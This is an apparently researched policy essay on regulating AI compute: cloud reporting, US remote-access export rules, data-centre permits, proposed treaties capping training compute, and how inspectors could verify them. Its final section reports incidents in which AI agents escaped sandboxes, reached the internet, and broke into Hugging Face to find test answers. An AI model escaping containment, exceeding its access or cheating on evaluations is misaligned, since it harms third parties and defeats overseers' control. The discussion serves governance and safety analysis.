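If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours, the chips could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed, or about 2 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. The provider can therefore be sure that this rental alone did not produce a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It can't tell from the bill whether the customer trained one model above the EU's threshold, trained five smaller ones, or used the chips to answer users' questions.

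Software can help identify AI training from signals such as power consumption, network traffic and chip use. In research that Ansari reviews, it did so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Those tests took place under cooperative conditions, and researchers have not systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work.

Software that detects training runs with 95% accuracy can also produce many false alarms. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it will flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. The provider could remove many of the false alarms by checking only customers with enough chip-hours to approach a legal threshold. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed a similar system, in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold. Providers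 would not need to look at the customer's data or code, which limits the intrusion on privacy.

A customer could still avoid notice by using several providers. If the customer in the example divided the work equally among three, each would see about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold. Splitting a single stage of training this way is difficult because the chips constantly exchange data, but a developer could easily do pre-training with one provider and reinforcement learning with another. A regulator would need to combine the providers' records to detect this.

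Cloud records also don't cover companies that train on their own chips, including some of the largest developers. These companies have no cloud provider to identify them under a know-your-customer rule, whereas the cluster report applied to owners of clusters as well.

### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

American law has long treated renting out a chip differently from selling it. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. As *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) explains, a data centre could therefore rent computing power to a customer in a country where shipping the chips themselves required a licence.

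The Remote Access Security Act would change this by adding remote access to the law on export controls. It covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The act would let BIS require licences for rentals but would not itself ban any. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval.

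Representative Michael Baumgartner, one of the bill's sponsors, told the House that foreign adversaries should not be able to use American chips remotely to train "systems that evade human oversight", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). This reason is unusual in debates on export controls. The bill's text does not mention such systems, and it would not apply to an American company training one.

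The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Senate had still not passed it in mid-November, when BIS issued its own rule (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

The November rule leaves the old position on renting largely in place and restricts the supply of chips instead. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

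"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which a data centre would reach with about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

This is less than 1% of the capacity in the cluster-reporting test. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule applies to clusters much too small for frontier training.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share work and data as a unified whole. This closes the gap that Executive Order 14110 left for companies with two connected sites. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected data centres. It could reasonably use them to run a finished model for many users, though they would be poorly suited to training one large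 model.

A data centre can also come under the rule after it has bought its chips, if it takes on Chinese customers and passes the threshold. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may face export restrictions.

The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including their indirect owners (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). This is the closest the United States has come to the know-your-customer rule it proposed in 2024. That proposal covered foreign customers of American cloud companies in general, while the new rule concentrates on customers with ties to particular countries.

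The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. Whether a licence is needed therefore depends on the purpose of the computing, which seldom matters in chip controls and is difficult for providers to check. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s to recommend videos could use some of them to train a language model, and the provider would have to detect the change from the kinds of signals Ansari describes.

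The rule covers overseas data centres, not chips that stay in the United States. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in the United States under both Biden and Trump. As a result, a Chinese developer may face fewer restrictions when it rents chips in Virginia than when it rents them in Malaysia. Treating the two differently makes some sense, since American officials can inspect a site in Virginia and a court can order it to cut off a customer. But officials need to know what the customer is doing before they can use those powers. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate rentals in both places.

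A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced it in June 2026, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting would help most with honest providers, because a company that earns much of its revenue from a suspicious customer has little reason to report it.

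### Energy, water and land

*Data Center Security* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale for developers of American data centres, treats permits, power and water as familiar difficulties and foreign espionage and sabotage as newer ones. Rules on the familiar difficulties are usually more demanding than security rules, because a data centre cannot open without land and electricity.

The EU has the broadest reporting requirement. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report each year on things such as electricity and water use, waste heat and the share of renewable energy. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. The Commission publishes totals but keeps the figures for individual data centres confidential.

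A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts can power around 50 of these servers, or roughly 400 chips. The EU's energy rule therefore starts at a much smaller size than the American cluster report did:

| Rule | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Duty | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second at one site, with links above 100 Gbit/s | 100,000 at 16-bit precision | Report the cluster's location and capacity | Revoked January 2025 |
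| US, remote-access rule | TPP of 12 million supplied to companies from China and similar countries | 758 | Get a licence for the chips | In force since November 2026 |
| EU, Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | 400 | Report energy and water use | In force |

The European reports would be of limited use to an AI regulator. A bank's data centre and an AI cluster can draw the same power, and the reports do not record how many AI chips a site has or whether anyone trains models on them. They could still help a regulator list sites to ask about, because very few buildings can supply the roughly 130 megawatts that 100,000 H100s and their servers need, even before cooling.

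The directive doesn't limit the size of data centres, but it requires sites above one megawatt to use their waste heat unless this is technically or economically unfeasible. This requirement adds to the cost of building in some places.

The EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act would encourage data-centre construction. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and suggested faster permits for projects that use resources efficiently. The Commission's view in the plan is that Europe has too few data centres, much as the OECD had treated national computing capacity as too low.

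Some European governments have restricted where the largest data centres can go. The Netherlands bans new ones that cover more than 10 hectares and have a grid connection of 70 megawatts or more, except in two designated areas. If cooling adds a fifth to the servers' electricity use, 70 megawatts is enough for about 45,000 H100s. The ban comes closer to a cap on computing capacity than anything in the AI Act, although the Dutch government adopted it to protect land and the electricity grid.

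In the United States, local governments make many of these decisions, and voters have become much less willing to accept new sites. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that they sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), which lists electricity bills, water use and air pollution as opponents' main concerns.

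US federal policy favours building data centres. In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318 to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, enough to run and cool about 65,000 H100 chips. The order is one of the few American legal texts that define an AI data centre by its size, and it does so to help the largest ones get built. It does not override local zoning.

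### Do these rules limit AI?

A refused permit can stop a cluster from being built, which a reporting duty cannot do. If enough places refused permits, training compute would grow more slowly. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has been doubling every seven months, so if the largest new sites all opened six months late, that capacity at any given time would be about 55% of what it would otherwise have been.

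A refusal usually affects one site and one company. Developers can consider several locations at once, and a training cluster does not have to be near its users, so a company that loses a vote in one county can build in the next state or abroad. The November export rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries with a high risk of smuggling, but it exempts American companies that meet its reporting conditions, so they can still build there.

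Local rules are also poorly suited to reducing risks from AI. A county that limits electricity use treats a cluster for training a frontier model the same way as one that stores hospital records, unless their effects on the neighbourhood differ. The restrictions also mostly apply to new buildings, so a developer that already has a large cluster can keep using it. At 40% utilisation, an existing cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days.

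A shortage of sites could still affect which models companies train. A developer with less capacity than it planned for would have to choose between serving customers and doing research. It might postpone its largest training run, or raise prices and give the run priority. A permit refusal leaves that choice to the developer, whereas California's proposed SB 27 would restrict it.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. The federal bill would halt construction of new AI data centres across the country until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's harms. The sponsors include threats to humanity's future among those harms, along with lost jobs and higher electricity bills. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries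 without comparable protections, making it harder for companies to move construction abroad.

The Sanders bill would directly limit the growth of computing capacity, but it would not cap model size, and developers could continue to improve their algorithms on their existing clusters. It differs from a local moratorium mainly in the condition for ending it. A town worried about electricity bills may lift its moratorium once a developer agrees to pay for a new power line, whether or not anyone has made the models safer.

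## Proposed treaties that would cap compute, and how they could be verified

The Sanders bill would stop construction in only one country. No treaty in force limits how much compute anyone may use, own or build, although researchers and campaigners have drafted several that would. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an agreement on frontier AI and finds numerical limits in four of them.

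The lowest limit, 10^24 FLOP, is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to postpone AI much smarter than humans until someone can show how to build it safely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggests 10^25 FLOP. Two other proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, set the limit at 10^27 FLOP.

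| Proposal | Training banned above | Training supervised above | Clusters banned above | Clusters supervised above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No limit in monitored sites | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
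| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The conversions to H100s assume 16-bit arithmetic. In the MIRI draft, "supervised" means that inspectors approve and monitor the training, while in the last two proposals it means that the developer needs a licence.

### Why 10^24 FLOP?

Before the MIRI draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already used the figure of 10^24 FLOP. It proposed safety regulation from 10^21 FLOP and a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24. The treaty would have banned developing, possessing or using models above that threshold. GPT-4, which was already on sale, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw it. Governments would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected them to lower as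 algorithms improved.

Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They therefore set it slightly below the compute of strong models in mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

A fixed limit on training compute has become looser over time as training has become more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2025 could train a model that would have required 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2023.

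Under MIRI's lower thresholds, anyone could own 16 H100s without supervision. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where supervision begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. That is too slow to be a practical way to break the ban. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

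Unlike Miotti's 2023 treaty, the MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and people had downloaded many of them, so a ban on possession would not have worked. The draft instead prohibits using more than 10^23 FLOP to train these models further.

Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling but focus more on how to revise it. They suggest that an expert panel run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the ceiling when a new model matches the previous best performance with less compute. The tests would only have to measure how much more capability a developer can get from each FLOP. They consider it impossible for tests to catch every dangerous ability, and their proposal does not require it.

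### The limits and known models

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Legal under 10^24? | Legal under 10^25? | Legal under 10^27? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes |

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would end frontier training and prohibit repeating any of the training runs in the table, including several that were no longer near the frontier in 2026. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 but not one like GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

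A limit of 10^27 FLOP would let a developer train a model with twice the compute of Grok 4. The largest training runs have recently been doubling in size every five months or slightly more, so some company may already have passed the limit without saying so. The limit would matter much more in later years, since *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 200 times the limit, as possible by 2030.

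*A Narrow Path* limits clusters much more strictly than training. A cluster at the limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, working at 40% of its peak, would need nearly eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP. In six months it could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Many existing clusters exceed the limit, so their owners would have to break them up or switch chips off. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher and would let a developer reach 10^27 FLOP in less than a year.

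### Who would enforce a cap

Under the treaty Miotti proposed in 2023, each government would enforce the ban at home and report where its large concentrations of chips were. The parties would then negotiate in good faith to create an international agency. Leaving the agency until later would make the treaty easier to sign, but governments could ratify it and then spend years arguing about inspections, which are the hardest part.

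The MIRI draft would set up an enforcement body from the start. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. A technical body under the council would keep the chip register, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions, and the council could take new measures only by consensus.

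This arrangement reflects who has the chips, but it makes the limits hard to change. In an emergency, the technical body's director could lower the training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Either Washington or Beijing could therefore block a lasting reduction and keep the limit at 10^24 FLOP, even after better algorithms had made it too loose.

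Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms to prevent that problem. They point out that a threefold gain each year would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and that one invention, the transformer, was worth about two years of normal progress. Training above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. They admit that banning research is "normally a bad idea". Such a ban is also harder to verify than one on large training runs, because a researcher can develop an idea on a whiteboard. However, they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

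A government that broke the agreement would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If it continued, other governments could disrupt its AI development. That could be dangerous between two nuclear powers, so the agreement would depend on each side detecting violations early enough for milder responses to work.

Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues found a precedent in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Taiwan is not a party to the treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an agreement that includes the United States.

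Belfield proposes a different way to get governments to comply, in which only countries that properly regulate their frontier developers could import the best chips. An International AI Agency would check each country's regulation. The scheme would not cap compute, because a country with adequate regulation could train models of any size. The incentive is also weak for the two countries that matter most, the United States, which designs most of the chips, and China, which increasingly makes its own.

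### From an inventory to an inspection

To verify the MIRI agreement, governments would first count their chips. Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s, move it into a declared data centre and register the type, quantity and location of its chips. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days.

The public record of who owns AI chips and where they are is far from complete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that companies own about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies, but the buildings it has identified house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million. Governments could do better than an outside research institute because they can demand sales records and send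 police to inspect warehouses.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through packaging to its installation in a declared data centre. If they could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and location verification could help confirm where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking new chips workable even under a treaty with a very low limit, because nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

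Inspectors need access to the data centres. Under the MIRI draft, a large site could stay where it is, under private ownership, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move its chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve in writing any training run above 10^22 FLOP. They would see the training code and have supervised access to the data.

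Companies would probably resist this more than any other part of the agreement, because the code and data are among their most valuable secrets. The draft forbids inspectors from removing storage devices, but an expert inspector could still remember a clever training method. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leaks and accept it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* recommends similar access, with inspectors working beside employees and questioning them about their projects, as inspectors do at banks and nuclear power plants.

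### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who can see a cluster still need to know what it is calculating. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes two ways to check this. One applies if a treaty stops all new training, because inspectors then need to confirm only that the chips are running permitted models. They could repeat the calculations for a sample of a model's answers on hardware they trust and compare the results. They would also have to check for computation the operator had not declared.

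If a treaty allows training up to a limit, inspectors must also verify how many FLOP each run used. Lui considers this technically harder but worth developing because it would let some training continue. All four proposals in the first table need this check, since none bans training altogether.

Hardware could eventually track some of the compute that chips use. Ansari describes a design with about 10,000 small security blocks spread across each chip. Each block holds an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip needs a new licence when the allowance runs out. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. Nobody yet knows how much this would slow the chip down.

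A cheaper option is to adapt the performance counters already in H100s. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and Ansari judges this design the weakest of the three against a dishonest owner.

The last part of the system is a search for undeclared chips. Intelligence agencies can use satellite images, electricity records, interviews and tips from whistleblowers. These methods do not depend on a company's cooperation, and each government could use its own agencies without having to trust an international body.

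### What is ready

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to use and finds that treaties most need the least mature ones.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Ready now | Do not cover companies' own chips |
| Monitoring electricity use | Ready for finding large sites | No published rate of false alarms |
| Software that recognises AI training | Ready where the operator cooperates | Untested against an operator that cheats |
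| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near term | Companies would have to share records |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |

Ansari also counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature methods. It would let a developer prove how it trained a model without showing inspectors its data.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counting would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip companies began in January 2027, the system would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect chips that could resist a covert government attack to take two to five years to develop, and think owners could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

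AI Frontiers argues that simple verification methods are good enough now and that inspectors could make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved training run unnoticed. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, is less optimistic in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concluding that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the tools for checking workloads are not ready.

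The two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. It is fairly easy to confirm that a known data centre has no power, but much harder to confirm that a running one is serving customers and not training a model above the limit. Governments could therefore verify a complete shutdown of the large sites soon, but the shutdown would take away services that more than a billion people use. Better workload checks would make a treaty more likely, because more of those services could keep running under it.

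### A high cap is easier to check

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as clusters get smaller, finding undeclared ones is the first verification method to become impractical. In the one analysis they rely on, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts (enough for about 10,000 H100s) but missed all the smaller ones in its sample, because they look too much like other commercial buildings. Every method works less well against an owner who is actively hiding something, and in that case Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

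A low compute cap would be much harder to verify than a high one, because fewer chips could break it. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would take less than three days to reach 10^24 FLOP but nearly eight years to reach 10^27. A government could therefore check a cap of 10^27 largely by satellite. To check a cap of 10^24, it would need to find clusters of 1,000 H100s, which could break the limit in a month, and it would have to rely much more on inspectors and informants.

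A cap of 10^27 would become harder to check if governments wanted it to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, because they would have to lower it as algorithms improved. If they cut it by two thirds a year, it would fall to 10^24 in a little over six years. Under Ansari's timetable, on-chip counting would be in wide use after five and a half to eight years. If a treaty started with a high cap, governments might therefore have the tools to verify it at about the time they needed them, but only if they funded the research from the beginning. A successful ban on algorithms research would give them more time.

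### How far chips resemble nuclear material

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. The strongest similarity is in the supply chain. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Inspectors can count chips as they count fuel rods, and a frontier cluster is about as hard to overlook as an enrichment plant.

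Nuclear inspectors put seals on containers so that they can tell if somebody has opened one and demand an explanation. Their equipment doesn't have to be unbreakable. Ansari argues that AI chips should meet the same standard. A chip that reliably shows signs of tampering is much easier to build than one that defeats every attack by a government laboratory.

The comparison between compute and nuclear material is weakest on quantity. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and physics keeps that amount from falling much. But the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so a stock of chips that was too small to be dangerous when inspectors counted it could be large enough three years later, even if nobody added any chips.

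Inspectors would also find it harder to tell peaceful use from forbidden use with chips than with nuclear material. A reactor needs low-enriched uranium and most weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so an inspector can take a sample and measure the difference. But the same H100 chip can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a prohibited model in the afternoon. Anyone who steals a trained model can also make as many copies as they like, whereas each additional bomb has to be built.

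The number of sites to inspect depends heavily on the threshold. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which a body the size of the IAEA could plausibly inspect. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100s. Many of these contain no AI chips, but someone would have to find out which ones do. MIRI's threshold is even lower, at 16 H100s.

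The NPT also requires inspections mainly in countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises accept inspections voluntarily and only at sites they choose. In a compute treaty, the United States and China would be the main countries inspected. The treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles are a closer match for such a treaty.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a nuclear precedent for capping size. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists could estimate the size of an explosion from another country, but the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure it. Nobody can yet measure the FLOP in a training run from abroad. A 1963 treaty had left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. AI negotiators could similarly limit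 the first cap to a level they can verify, although that level might be too high to prevent the dangers that worry them.

### The argument over pacing in 2026

Slowing frontier AI became a mainstream proposal in September 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for it. According to *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), the calls followed incidents in which powerful unreleased models escaped their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. The idea is usually called "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. An AP-NORC poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

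The US and Chinese governments did not adopt the proposal. Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In *AI Safety* (2026), Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues predicted little agreement. The talks that autumn produced no reported limit on training or chips.

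Salib argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A joint slowdown offered by the United States would do that if both countries stopped where they were. Salib proposes that the United States be prepared to throttle China's AI development and use that threat to get a deal that restrains both sides. The obvious means are American controls on chips and chipmaking machines.

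The strategy depends on whether China believes the threat and whether Washington can withdraw it. China has recently been rejecting American chips, which suggests that it thinks it can manage without them or wants Washington to think so. If the AI OVERWATCH Act requires officials to deny China the best chips, the threat becomes more credible, but a president can't promise to lift the ban in return for Chinese cooperation without going back to Congress.

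American opponents of slowing AI development mostly worry that China would overtake the United States. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that such fears rest on a misreading of Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. If Vagle is right, the United States can slow down for a while before it has a treaty without losing its lead.

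The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that US rules could come first and expand into an international agreement. It argues that these rules would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. To prepare for a deal between the US and Chinese governments, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, look at the countries' past cooperation for ways to verify shared commitments on AI safety.

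Anthropic has already slowed down slightly. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and the delay does not bind its competitors.

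The group expects much more from limiting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute this way. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very fast progress driven by AI that does AI research) by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and would use it to put a more durable agreement in place. California's SB 27 has a similar percentage cap, and the draft SAFE AI Act might allow a federal one through its power to limit inputs.

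A percentage cap needs its own verification. As a first step, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every form of pacing short of switching the chips off depends on such reports, because a company could otherwise do prohibited work on unmonitored chips.

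Dean and Larsen (2026) concede in the longer web version of their proposal that basic audits would not be enough once a company had a strong reason to cheat. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a developer that reported 15% could really be using 21%. An error of that size would be tolerable in a domestic rule meant only to slow companies down, but harder to accept between two governments that each suspected the other of racing ahead.

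## The arguments for and against regulating compute and hardware

Verifying a limit on compute is only worthwhile if governments should regulate compute at all. Many critics think the law should address what people do with AI rather than the hardware. Others accept the aim but object to side effects, such as protecting big companies or widening the gap between rich and poor countries. A separate argument for regulating hardware concerns electricity, mining and working conditions rather than dangerous models.

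### Does harm come from use?

When a hospital uses an AI model to decide which patients to call back first, the developer usually doesn't know, but the hospital does and can check the results. Rules on the hospital's decision also last longer than rules on the technology, because a ban on discriminatory triage applies equally to a frontier model, a small model and a spreadsheet.

The main reply is that some dangers arise before any customer uses a model. Belfield points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after training, when someone could already have stolen it. He noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably keep out criminal hacking groups. Abilities can also appear only once training compute reaches a certain level. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI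 Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until the skill rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is a good test of the two views because the model involved had no outside users. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run was practising searches on a stored, offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on domain-name lookups, reached the public internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls this the company's second pause in three months. The pause ended on 1 October.

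A law on hiring, lending or medical AI would not have applied here. A supporter of use-based law could answer that the agent hurt nobody and that OpenAI stopped without being ordered to. That is a fair answer for September, but not for the attack on Hugging Face in July.

In that case, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure how well they could hack. The models escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

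Ordinary law applies to some of this. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, and California's attorney general has announced an investigation. Criminal law fits less well because the main American hacking statute punishes intentional access, and OpenAI had not told its models to attack another company. All of these remedies come after the damage and depend on somebody finding out who caused it.

The two incidents make a good case for legal duties during training and testing, but a much weaker one for rules about chips or FLOP. The September agent got out through a faulty filter, which a limit on cluster size would not have fixed. A compute threshold could have determined which developers must isolate and monitor their models, but isolation would still have needed its own rule.

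California had a threshold without such a rule. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but a state emergency official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The official was referring to the severity of the incident, not the size of the model. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Mission Local adds that the law also covers some dangerously deceptive behaviour by models, but only outside an evaluation. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the September incident. It happened in training, so the exception for evaluations would not have applied, but the agent injured nobody, and finding a gap in a filter is not obviously deception.

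OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, called on California in August to strengthen it (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). One of its suggestions was to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*). A month later, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

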